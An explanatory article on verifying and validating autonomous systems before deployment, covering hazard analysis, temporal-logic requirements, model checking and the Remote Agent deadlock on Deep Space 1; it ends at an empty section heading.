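# Verification and Validation of Autonomous Decision-Making Systems Before Deployment

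## What does it mean to verify and validate an autonomous system before it is deployed?

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its stated requirements. Validating it means checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, serve the actual need in the setting where the system will be used. Both checks are routine for aircraft and reactors. They are harder and more pressing for autonomous decision-making systems, which select and carry out actions without a person approving each one, because no operator is there to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. Examples of such systems include driverless cars, robots that patrol nuclear stores, drones that inspect mines and programs that trade shares at high speed.

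Whoever decides whether to deploy an autonomous system needs grounds for confidence in it beforehand. But some of the most informative evidence appears only when the system is doing its real job among real people. The central question in verification and validation is how far evidence gathered before deployment can replace evidence from operation.

### Systems that choose their own actions

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, describes an autonomous system as one that works out how to reach a goal people give it. The system acts with little human intervention, in surroundings that are complex and hard to predict. These surroundings distinguish autonomy from automation. A robot on an assembly line may run all day without help, but Leahy and colleagues count it as automated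 because the factory controls everything the robot will meet, so engineers can predict each of its decisions.

Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, makes much the same distinction, but it calls a system "autonomous" only if it contains artificial intelligence. Leahy and colleagues use the word more broadly, which fits the subject better because a controller with a few dozen handwritten rules can also make a dangerous decision in a place its designers did not foresee. Dstl does identify the root of the problem, which is that customers want these systems for their ability to respond to the unexpected, and that same ability makes it difficult to be confident about what the systems will do.

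Controllers come in two broad families. For symbolic controllers, designers write down the rules, goals or plans from which the system derives its actions, as in a household robot that picks its next behaviour from a list of explicit rules. For learned controllers, a training procedure adjusts the controller until it performs well on data or in practice runs, and what it has learned is stored only as numbers inside a neural network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of some thirty specialists, describes the choice between the two as a compromise, because symbolic controllers are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better to complicated tasks. Many machines combine the two, such as an underwater vehicle in the workshop's case studies that uses neural networks to interpret sonar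 images and a hand-designed decision structure to manage its plans.

### Verification, validation and assurance

In Dstl's wording of a standard engineering distinction, verification answers the question "did we build the thing right?" and validation answers "did we build the right thing?" NASA's systems engineering guidance uses nearly the same questions and also describes how the tests differ. Verification tests usually take place in a controlled environment, where engineers measure the product against an approved list of requirements. Validation tests take place in realistic conditions, with typical users, to show whether the product suits the mission.

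A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the written requirement for a robot lawnmower is that it must stop its blades within half a second whenever its bumper meets resistance. Engineers push the bumper a thousand times, and the blades stop within the limit each time, so the mower passes verification. A family then uses it at dusk in a garden with hedgehogs, which are too small and soft to trigger the bumper. The mower still meets its requirement, but it fails validation because the family needed a machine that would not injure animals. More bumper tests would not have exposed the fault, because it lies in the requirement.

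Such mistakes are common in serious engineering too. In *Safety Justification Frameworks*, a 2012 paper on control systems for nuclear plants, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report that defective specifications are a significant cause of failure in highly reliable computer systems, based on operating experience across industries. If the specification contains an error, later stages of development reproduce it.

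*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), from NIST, the American standards institute, treats testing as a method and verification and validation as purposes that a test can serve. It concludes that a supplier can verify a product against a client's specification without knowing much about the client, but validating the product requires knowing who will use it and for what. These terms are still unsettled for AI. In August 2026, NIST published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and listed the definitions of verification and validation first among the matters for public comment.

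Verification and validation both serve the wider aim of assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence and argument. Engineers often set out the argument in a document called a safety case. Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. Assurance also requires evaluators to search for unfavourable evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and in Dstl's view a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough. How much assurance a system needs depends on the likelihood and severity of failure, how many copies will run, and for how long. For example, a fleet of transatlantic airliners needs far more than a few machines used for a short job.

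### Assurance before, during and after release

Evidence also differs by when people gather it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, divide assurance into three kinds:

- Static assurance is the evidence and argument that developers produce during development to justify a system before its deployment.
- Dynamic assurance concerns whether the system, once running, continues to satisfy its safety requirements as conditions inside and around it change.
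- Evolution-time assurance concerns whether confidence survives a modification, such as a software update or a new feature, and how to restore it if it does not.

Abeywickrama and colleagues use the example of a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot must slow down above one radiation threshold, and halt and wait for retrieval above a second. For static assurance, they modeled the controller and used software to check, among other things, that every radiation reading leads to the correct speed command. Dynamic assurance would come from runtime monitors, components that watch the working robot and report when, for example, its sensor data no longer fit the assumptions behind the model. If an engineer later changed a threshold, evolution-time assurance would mean finding out which earlier conclusions no longer hold and redoing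 the work behind them. They have carried out only the static part. They describe a framework for the monitors and updates, and leave most of the building to future work.

The word "static" also has a narrower meaning in software engineering, where static analysis examines a program without running it and dynamic analysis runs the program and observes the result. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, uses the terms this way when it offers developers a choice between "dynamic testing" and "static analysis of the learned algorithm". A test drive on a closed track is dynamic in this sense because the software is running, but it is still part of static assurance as Abeywickrama and colleagues define it, because it takes place before deployment. From here on, "static assurance" has that wider meaning, which covers simulations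 and trials as well as proofs.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Evidence about a system can be direct, showing what the system does, or indirect, showing how its makers worked and who they were. For this distinction, Dstl uses the terms product-based and process-based assurance. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, a paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra from the British safety consultancy Adelard, lists the usual sources of evidence about a product as analysis, conventional testing, statistical reliability testing and experience in the field. It says that compliance with a standard, or the skill and experience of the staff, has only "an indirect link" to the properties that matter. A team can be certified as having followed every step of a respected procedure and still produce a product that fails.

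In the chapter *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Adelard usually advises preferring direct evidence to indirect, and deterministic evidence, such as a proof, to statistical evidence. These preferences apply when other things are equal, so they are no reason to trust a flawless proof about a crude model over a long and careful series of trials.

Indirect evidence is still necessary. A test report is of little use unless someone can show that the engineers ran the test properly, recorded it accurately and applied it to the right version of the right component. Process records provide that assurance, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues see the records' main contribution as raising confidence in the rest of the evidence. The same 2012 paper adds that relying on standards alone works well in stable fields, where long experience has connected good practice with safe results. Developers have had little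 time to build up such experience with autonomous systems. Dstl found in 2021 that recognised good practice for these systems did not yet exist, which left developers to argue each case on its own merits.

For learned controllers, the boundary between the two kinds of evidence is less sharp. Training examples specify the behaviour to be learned, so they function as part of the requirements, and a record of how a team collected and labelled them is quite informative about how the finished system will behave. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) accordingly calls for both verification evidence that the model satisfies its safety requirements and separate arguments that the data and the learning process were good enough.

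### What each kind of evidence can support

The table sets out the main kinds of evidence. The first five rows are direct and the last is indirect.

| Kind of evidence | Strongest claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and exhaustive checking | The property holds in every execution that the model or program allows | Whether the model matches the machine and its surroundings; whether the property was the right one |
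| Analysis of a trained network | For every input in a stated set, the output stays within stated limits | Inputs outside the set; networks too large for the tools; needs that nobody can express as limits on an output |
| Simulation | The system behaved acceptably in a very large number of scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage | Whether the simulator matches reality; scenarios that nobody generated |
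| Physical trials | The real machine did what the requirement demanded in the conditions of the trial | All other conditions, and rare ones above all |
| Statistics from use | The failure rate in these conditions is below a stated figure, at a stated level of confidence | Failures too rare for the amount of use to reveal; later changes to the system or its task |
| Review and process records | Qualified people followed a sound process, so the other evidence deserves more trust | How the system actually behaves |

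The methods in the first row and the middle rows trade coverage against realism. Simulation and testing sample a finite number of behaviours, whereas Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that exhaustive checking examines every execution a model permits. Direct proof is often infeasible for complex systems, so engineers prove the property of a simplified model instead. Leahy and colleagues warn that a designer cannot model unknown features of the environment. A physical trial involves no abstraction, but each run tests only one set of conditions.

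Simulation falls between the two, and its results do not always carry over to hardware. One case study in the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues concerns a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a physical rig, and found that some requirements it appeared to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware. In another case study, a robot hands table legs to a human partner. The researchers combined proof, simulation and physical experiments, using the results of one method to correct the models and requirements behind another. Two methods may not check the same property, and how to combine their results into a single level of confidence is, according to the report, an open question.

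### Why autonomy makes the task harder

None of these methods is new, and all of them work best when engineers can say in advance what a system will encounter. Autonomous systems operate in open environments. Designers can restrict them to an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions such as certain roads, weather and speeds, and Farrell and colleagues observe that most systems now in service run within limits of this kind. Even within these limits, a system can encounter what Leahy and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", circumstances that nobody anticipated and that therefore appear in no model or test plan. Such circumstances also make requirements hard to write. People expect a human driver to behave reasonably when something odd happens, but nobody has a good way to write "reasonably" as a precise requirement.

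Ordinary testing can also miss failures caused by rare events, such as an unusual combination of weather and traffic or an unlucky order of events between two parts of a program. Strict safety targets make this problem worse. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A single car running day and night would need about 114 years to cover a million hours once. To collect this data from use, an operator would have to put unverified vehicles on the road for a long time, which defeats the purpose of checking them first.

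With conventional software, engineers can trace a high-level aim through successive levels of detail to particular lines of code, then test whether each piece does its part. They can't trace learned components this way, because much of what the designers wanted is present only imprecisely, in the training data. When a test fails, it can also be hard to tell what to change. Larger models are harder still to verify, and NIST judged in July 2025 that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof against a precise specification, is "not generally achievable" for large models.

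Finally, test results may become outdated after deployment, because developers update the software, some controllers keep learning, and the surroundings change. Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes, because a test result applies to the specific combination tested. Farrell and colleagues add that changes in the law, or in what the public will accept from a machine, can require engineers to reconsider which properties they check.

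## What must the system be shown to do, and how is that written down?

Engineers cannot verify a system until someone has written down what it must do. They usually first list what could go wrong and derive requirements that would prevent it. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and state each requirement precisely enough for a person or a program to check.

### From hazards to requirements

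International standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 12100, for machinery, require engineers to analyse hazards thoroughly before they commission a safety-critical system. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), this analysis often relies on human reasoning, expert knowledge and simple checklists.

Structured methods make it harder to overlook something. In a Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a team goes through the parts of a system and uses a list of guide words to prompt questions about each one. Analysts studying a robot that helps people dress used a similar method with the words omission, commission, early, late and value. For example, an analyst applying "late" to "the arm stops when the person moves" would ask what happens if the arm stops a second too late.

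*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods were meant to predict accidents caused by broken components, whereas Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also finds unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. For example, a speech module might wait for a pause before it processes a command, while the robot's arm keeps pulling the person along until the command arrives. Analysts turn such findings into constraints that engineers can test, such as a limit on the delay.

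Analysts also estimate how bad each hazard would be, which affects how much protection is needed against it. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) considers a hypothetical robot in a pond that stores nuclear material. It groups the hazards as radiological, conventional, physical and cyber security, and estimates from experience that a collision would cause a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts.

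The first requirements from a hazard analysis are often too loose to check. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) started with 146 plain-English requirements for the dressing robot. For the hazard "user obstructs path", the original analysis recommended that the robot track the user, alert the user at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The "and/or" made this recommendation untestable, so the researchers split it into three requirements. One of these, to pause the arm and remind the user to keep still, was identical to a requirement derived from a hazard at another stage of dressing. After splitting and merging, 117 distinct requirements remained.

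Some requirements start as a target for the whole system, such as fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Engineers of conventional systems work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be for the whole system to meet that target. Leahy and colleagues argue that this approach will have to change for systems that interpret scenes and make plans, and that researchers still need ways to verify that a system whose components meet their requirements will also meet the overall target.

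### Conditions and promises

No requirement can hold in every circumstance, so developers also define an operational design domain. The domain can restrict places, weather, speeds and times of day, or require certain kinds of traffic or road features to be present or absent. Farrell and colleagues describe other ways to narrow the task, such as limiting who interacts with the system or what it has to do. They regard these limits as legitimate engineering choices that often make deployment feasible.

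A system designed for a limited domain must also respond sensibly when conditions move outside that domain. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect the change, but someone still has to specify whether the car should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether.

Engineers can write the same kind of conditional guarantee for a single component. An assume/guarantee specification states how the component will behave provided that certain conditions hold. For a robot's speed controller, the assumption might be that the radiation sensor reads correctly, and the guarantee that the robot slows down whenever the reading passes a threshold. Engineers can chain these specifications so that the sensor's guarantee becomes the controller's assumption. Farrell and colleagues describe a rover with four components linked in this way, which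 lets engineers verify each component with the method that suits it best.

If an assumption is false, the guarantee no longer applies. A robot with a faulty sensor could drive at full speed through intense radiation without breaking the controller's specification. A proof about the controller cannot show that the assumptions are true, so engineers need separate evidence for each one.

### The inspection robot in temporal logic

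Abeywickrama and colleagues' nuclear inspection robot is simple enough to show how requirements written in English are translated into logic. The robot must visit its four points in a fixed order, keep out of no-go zones such as known radiation hot spots, and end the mission early if its battery runs low. Two radiation thresholds separate its three operating modes: Patrol, at full speed; Caution, at reduced speed along the same route; and Emergency Retrieval, at a standstill. Outside Patrol mode, the robot ignores its operator's commands so that nobody can override the safety response.

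Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G, for "globally", means that something is true at every moment from now on. F, for "in the future", means that it is true at some moment, now or later. The arrow → means "if … then". Abeywickrama and colleagues give the mode the name *sw*, with 0 for Patrol, 1 for Caution and 2 for Emergency Retrieval, and they give the speed the name *vel*, with 2 for full, 1 for slow and 0 for stopped. The requirement that the robot always travels slowly in Caution mode then becomes:

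G (*sw* = 1 → *vel* = 1)

In words, at every moment, if the mode is Caution, the speed is slow.

It is easy to write a formula that means something different from the English. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of theirs as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. They write it as P≥1 [F (*rad* = 1 & *sw* = 1)], where *rad* = 1 stands for a warning-level reading, & means "and", and P≥1 means "with probability 1". This formula requires only that the robot is at some point in Caution mode during a warning-level reading. A robot that responds to the first warning and ignores the second would satisfy it. A robot that completes a patrol without meeting any raised radiation would not, although it has done nothing wrong. The following formula is closer to the English:

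G (*rad* = 1 → F *sw* ≥ 1)

It means that every warning-level reading is eventually followed by Caution mode or the stricter Emergency Retrieval mode. It sets no deadline, so a robot that changed mode an hour later would still comply. Engineers can add a limit to F, as Abeywickrama and colleagues do when they ask how likely the robot is to finish its mission within five steps.

Some requirements can't be absolute. The robot might stray into a no-go zone through bad luck, so a sensible requirement limits the probability. If the site's owner tolerated a 5% chance per mission, the requirement would be:

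P≤0.05 [F *loc* = 5]

Here *loc* is the robot's location, and the value 5 stands for a no-go zone. The formula means that the probability of ever entering a no-go zone is at most 5%. Abeywickrama and colleagues set no limit and instead have software calculate the probability. Their model assumes a 1% risk on each move, and a full patrol takes four moves, so the total risk is at most about 4%. The robot would meet a 5% limit but could fail a 3% one, and both results depend on whether the assumed 1% is accurate.

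### Structured requirement languages

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, and the Caution mode example shows how easily a formula goes wrong. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write restricted English instead, in a sentence with fixed slots. The slots cover the mode in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the word "shall", a probability, the timing and the required response. FRET then generates the logic. In the dressing robot's requirements, "the robot shall perform corrective action in a timely manner" became:

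*Upon corrective action required, Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy corrective action applied.*

If *c* stands for "corrective action is required" and *a* for "corrective action has been applied", the generated formula is:

G ((¬*c* & X *c*) → X F[0,30] *a*) & (*c* → F[0,30] *a*)

The sign ¬ means "not", X means "at the next step", and F[0,30] means "within 30 time units". The first half of the formula covers every moment when the need for correction arises, and the second half covers the case where the need exists from the start. A person writing the formula by hand could easily forget the second half.

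The greater benefit is that people must make decisions to fill the slots. The word "timely" had no fixed meaning until Chakraborty and colleagues asked an expert on the dressing robot, who settled on 30 seconds for one requirement and five time steps for another. Such discussions took about ten hours over ten weeks. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Taken literally, that allows the robot to miss one in ten. The figure came from the expert's experience with laboratory experiments and may well be too low, but people can now see it and object.

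Once requirements are written in logic, software can also search for contradictions between them. FRET found a conflict between two of the dressing robot's requirements. If a command was ambiguous, the robot had to confirm it immediately, but if the user's speech was incomplete, it had to use more than one channel of communication before confirming. It could not obey both requirements when the two conditions arose together. The checks also showed that many requirements left the robot's starting state undefined. However, the checker ran out of time on several groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities.

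### Specifications that omit what mattered

Requirements can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues had two people review every formal requirement. An expert on the dressing robot judged whether it matched the intended behaviour, and an expert on FRET judged whether the formula captured the requirement. This division of labour is sound, but it relies on specialists to speak for everyone else. Farrell and colleagues want requirements to account for a much wider group, including regulators, lawyers and people who are affected by the system but never chose to use it. For a household robot, those affected include children and pets.

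Requirements can also lose part of their meaning when they are translated into logic. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety program for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. It required the robot to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The verification software they used could not express deadlines, so the requirement became G (*too close* → F *stopped*), which means that whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops. A robot that hit an obstacle and stopped a minute later would satisfy that formula.

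The property they verified was weaker still, because it concerned the program's beliefs. Whenever the program believes that the robot is too close to something, it must eventually believe that the robot has stopped. If dirt covers the sensor, the program never forms the first belief, and the property holds even if the robot drives into a wall. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the property sets no deadline and that stopping beside a hazard may not be safe. They also tested the real robot in a laboratory by moving cones and barrels into its path. It stopped every time it detected one within the limit. These trials give some evidence that the robot meets the part of the requirement the formula left out, but only for the obstacles and speeds tested.

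The dressing robot's requirements contain a similar gap. One required the robot to listen for the user's voice while playing audio, and another required it to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only what the robot does after it detects speech, so a robot that never detected speech would satisfy it.

### Perception and social norms

In both cases, the formula starts from what the machine has detected and doesn't cover whether it detects the right things. This is a general limit of temporal logic as engineers use it for robots. Leahy and colleagues point out that the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Logic works well for the decision, because "pedestrian ahead" can be a single symbol that is true or false. But nobody knows how to define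 a pedestrian as a formula over the pixels of a camera image.

Engineers can write a statistical requirement, for example that the detector must find a given share of the pedestrians in a given set of images. Farrell and colleagues expect help from new specification languages that can describe spatial relations and probabilities. Even then, they expect the resulting claims to hold only with some probability, and perhaps only for data similar to the training data. The detector's reliability then becomes an assumption in the specification of the component that decides when to brake, and engineers have to support that assumption with tests.

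Social and ethical norms are harder still to specify. Researchers group them as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) properties. Farrell and colleagues give the example "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate", in which "appropriate" is the difficult word. Leahy and colleagues want engineers to translate such norms into specific, checkable behaviours, but warn that existing specification languages may not be able to express some of them.

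Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard the law already applies to people. Draft United Nations rules use almost the same words. But when the British government asked for evidence on what the phrase means, no clear definition emerged, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles. Most respondents listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. A court can decide whether a driver was careful by looking at one incident after it has happened, but a specification has to define careful driving in advance for every situation the car might meet.

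Britain's law reform bodies had considered other standards, including that self-driving vehicles should be safer overall than the average human driver. That standard would be easier to express as a number, but confirming it would take a great deal of driving on real roads. The Department for Transport instead proposes to judge vehicles before authorisation by their behaviour in five areas: vehicle control, response to hazards, obedience to traffic rules, interaction with other road users and adaptability to road conditions. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is a plausible prediction about accidents, but only experience on the road can confirm it.

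The Dutch vehicle authority interprets "a careful and competent driver" as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Other researchers have tried to write the standard as explicit rules. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that existing rule-based models handle interactions among only one to three road users, and proposes learning a model of good driving from large amounts of human driving data. A learned model could cover busier streets, but regulators would then have to validate the model as well as the car.

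## How can the decisions of a rule-based controller be checked exhaustively?

Once engineers have written a requirement as a formula, they can use a program called a model checker to determine whether a rule-based controller satisfies it. The model checker explores every situation the controller could get into, not just selected cases as a test does, and either finds a violation or establishes that there is none.

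### Searching every reachable state

Engineers begin with a finite model, which describes the controller and its surroundings as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A state records everything the model tracks at one moment. In one of Abeywickrama and colleagues' models of their nuclear inspection robot, a state has six values: the robot's location, its battery charge, the latest radiation reading, the operating mode, the speed, and whether the operator has issued a command. In one step, for example, the robot drives to its next point, loses 20% of its charge and takes a new reading.

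The engineers then choose a property. Suppose they want every warning-level reading to lead eventually to Caution mode or the stricter Emergency Retrieval mode, which is the formula G (*rad* = 1 → F *sw* ≥ 1). The model checker negates it and looks for a run that satisfies the negation, because a single such run settles the matter. Here the negation is:

F (*rad* = 1 & G *sw* = 0)

In words, at some moment the reading is at warning level, and the robot stays in Patrol mode from then on.

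In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how the model checker SPIN carries out the search. SPIN converts the negated formula into an automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement. It then steps the automaton and the model forward together from the initial state, following one sequence of steps as far as it leads before backing up to try the alternatives. If the automaton accepts a run of the model, SPIN prints that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, the requirement holds in every run.

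The inspection robot's model contains a counterexample to the requirement above, and it is short enough to follow by hand:

1. The robot starts in Patrol mode, drives to its next point and takes a warning-level reading.
2. Two steps are now possible. The safety controller can switch to Caution mode, or the navigator can drive on. Nothing in the model forces the switch to come first, so the search has to try both.
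3. The navigator drives on and the next reading is safe, so the safety controller no longer has a reason to switch.
4. The remaining readings are safe too, and the robot completes its route without ever leaving Patrol mode.

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the controller, the model or the requirement, and engineers have to work out which. This one seems to come from a mistake in the model. Abeywickrama and colleagues also modelled the robot in a second notation, where they required the safety controller to respond to each radiation reading with a speed command before doing anything else. A different checker, FDR4, explored all 209 states of that safety controller and found none where it gets stuck.

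### Why the number of states explodes

The six variables in the robot's model can combine in 38,178 ways: 7 locations, 101 battery levels, 3 readings, 3 modes, 3 speeds and 2 possibilities for the operator. The robot can reach only a fraction of these, and a laptop can search them easily. But two such robots in the same building have about 1.5 billion joint states, and three have more than 55 trillion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking.

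Programs that run several tasks at once are also hard to check exhaustively, because the tasks' steps can interleave in many orders. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The model checker SPIN reduces the work by skipping orders that cannot affect the result, but for most realistic programs engineers must also simplify the model.

Simplifying a model is called abstraction, and how engineers do it determines what they can conclude when a search finds no violation. Suppose a program counts events and uses the count only to check whether any have occurred since its last check. The count can grow without limit, so the program has infinitely many possible states. Havelund and colleagues built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false values, each recording a comparison, such as whether the count equals the one stored at the last check. Wherever the tool cannot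 work out a new value, the search tries both true and false. The simplified program can therefore do everything the original can, and perhaps more, so if the search finds no violation, the original has none either. However, the search can produce false alarms, since a counterexample may use a behaviour that exists only in the simplified version.

Engineers can also simplify by judgement, for example by leaving out parts that seem irrelevant or allowing only two or three tasks at a time. This is quicker, but it may remove the behaviour that contains the error. A counterexample is still useful because engineers can compare it with the real code, but a check that finds no errors is much weaker evidence because it covers only the behaviour they kept.

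### The Remote Agent before flight

The best-known test of these ideas on an autonomous system involved the Remote Agent, a NASA program that briefly controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft detailed, timed sequences of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals instead. A planner turned the goals into a plan, a diagnosis component worked out the spacecraft's state, and a component called the Executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once.

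In April and May 1997, while the agent was still in development, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check part of the Executive, concentrating on how it kept tasks from interfering with one another. One task might need the camera on while another tries to turn it off, so each task first had to lock the condition it needed in a shared table. A background task, the daemon, compared this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked condition failed, the daemon was supposed to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

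The team reduced about 3,000 lines of the agent's Lisp code to 500 lines in SPIN's modelling language, which took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about one week, and each search covered 3,000 to 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. Nearly all the work was therefore done by people, who had to understand, simplify and translate the program.

They checked two properties: a task had to release all its locks before it ended, and whenever a locked condition failed, every task relying on it had to end. They found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. The agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and that one error revealed a major design flaw.

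One of the errors was in the daemon. To avoid missing anything, the daemon kept a record of how many events had occurred, and went to sleep only if the number had not changed. SPIN found this sequence:

1. **Test.** The daemon finds the table and the database consistent. It sees that the event count has not changed, and decides to sleep until the next event.
2. **Interrupt.** Before it can do so, the system switches to another task. A locked condition now fails, the event count rises, and a wake-up signal goes out. The daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nothing.
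3. **Wait.** The daemon resumes where it left off. It has already done its test, so it goes to sleep, and the failure remains undetected.

Each line of the code is reasonable, and the error appears only if the interruption occurs in the brief gap between the test and the wait. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting both inside a critical section, which is code that the system may not interrupt.

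### The deadlock in space

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft was in no danger and the rest of the agent was healthy, but execution of the plan had stopped. The team interrupted the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete and found the cause by late afternoon.

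Two tasks in the Executive relied on each other for events. One checked for an event, found none, and prepared to wait. The event arrived before the wait began, so the task missed it and went to sleep. The other task needed a signal from the first to continue, so both waited indefinitely in a deadlock. The code lacked a critical section around the check and the wait, the same flaw the daemon had two years earlier.

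More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the error. According to Nayak and colleagues, the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. The team did find and fix over 800 other bugs in six months on its fastest test equipment. But testers do not control exactly when a system switches between tasks, which depends on details such as what else is running. The most realistic equipment was also slow and in heavy demand, and on one such rig the team could run only ten tests in four weeks.

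The team quickly wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They considered a second deadlock very unlikely and preferred that known risk to a change with unknown effects. The agent ran again that Friday with the faulty code and completed its remaining objectives.

Over the following weekend, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error independently, knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the Executive. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, without being told where the suspected error was, modelled the central part and checked it. By Sunday morning the checker had found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

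The case is strong evidence that exhaustive search finds timing errors that long and competent testing misses, but weaker evidence that model checking would have prevented the deadlock. In 1997 the team was evaluating the tool and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole Executive, and programmers wrote the code that failed after the check had ended. Farrell and colleagues suggest incremental model checking, which reuses earlier results when a system changes, for some changes of this kind. A simpler lesson is that programmers should treat a finding about one piece of code as a rule for all later code.

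The abstraction was also informal. Every error that the team found in the model was a real error in the Lisp code, but nobody proved that the model preserved all the errors in the part of the code it represented. When the weekend exercise began, the participants already knew that something had failed, and several people recognised the pattern from 1997.

The flight brought two other surprises, both harmless, that a model of the Executive would not have covered. The planner took an unexpected path to its first plan because a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground. During the Friday run, supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so the agent had incorrect information about the spacecraft.

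### Checking the agent's own code

Because translation had taken weeks, Havelund's group built Java PathFinder, a tool for checking Java programs. The first version converted Java into SPIN's language automatically. Later versions run the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java code, and explore every path the program can take. This approach, called program model checking, removes the risk that a hand-made model differs from the code, although state explosion still limits the size of the programs it can check.

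Researchers have adapted the method to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent's beliefs are what it currently takes to be true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A programmer writes plans in advance, and the agent chooses among them using logical rules. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder to check these programs against formulas that can refer to beliefs, such as "the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its goal".

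*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) recommends designing robots so that their high-level decisions can be checked exhaustively. A BDI agent makes these decisions, such as where to go next, and learned components do narrower jobs, such as classifying what a camera sees. Before deployment, AJPF can check the actual code that will make the high-level decisions, so the check does not slow the robot down in operation.

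Benjumea and colleagues applied AJPF to the safety agent in *Safe-ROS*, published in November 2025. The agent stops an inspection robot that gets too close to an obstacle, and its only plan is three lines long. When the belief "too close" appears, the agent sends a stop command and then adopts the belief "stopped". AJPF confirmed that the first belief always eventually leads to the second, which establishes that the agent always completes its plan. But the plan's last line adds the belief "stopped" whether or not the wheels have stopped turning, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed.

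Checking the real code still requires a model of everything around it. During the check, Benjumea and colleagues replaced the robot's laser scanner with a small program that supplies beliefs at random, so that AJPF would explore different inputs. The part of that program printed in their paper supplies only the belief "stopped". If no other part supplies "too close", the agent never faces the situation the requirement covers, and the property holds trivially. Engineers can guard against this by also using the checker to find a run in which "too close" occurs.

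The AJPF check does not cover two other pieces of software. One turns scanner readings into the belief "too close" by comparing the shortest distance with 5 centimetres. The other blocks the robot's driving commands after a stop request. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the logic of the second piece in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. They proved that it outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The robot runs a Python version, so the proof again depends on a translation by hand, though a short one.

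Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job, but they expect the method to be more useful for rules a cut-off could not carry out, such as returning to the door after a hazard.

### Calculating how likely an outcome is

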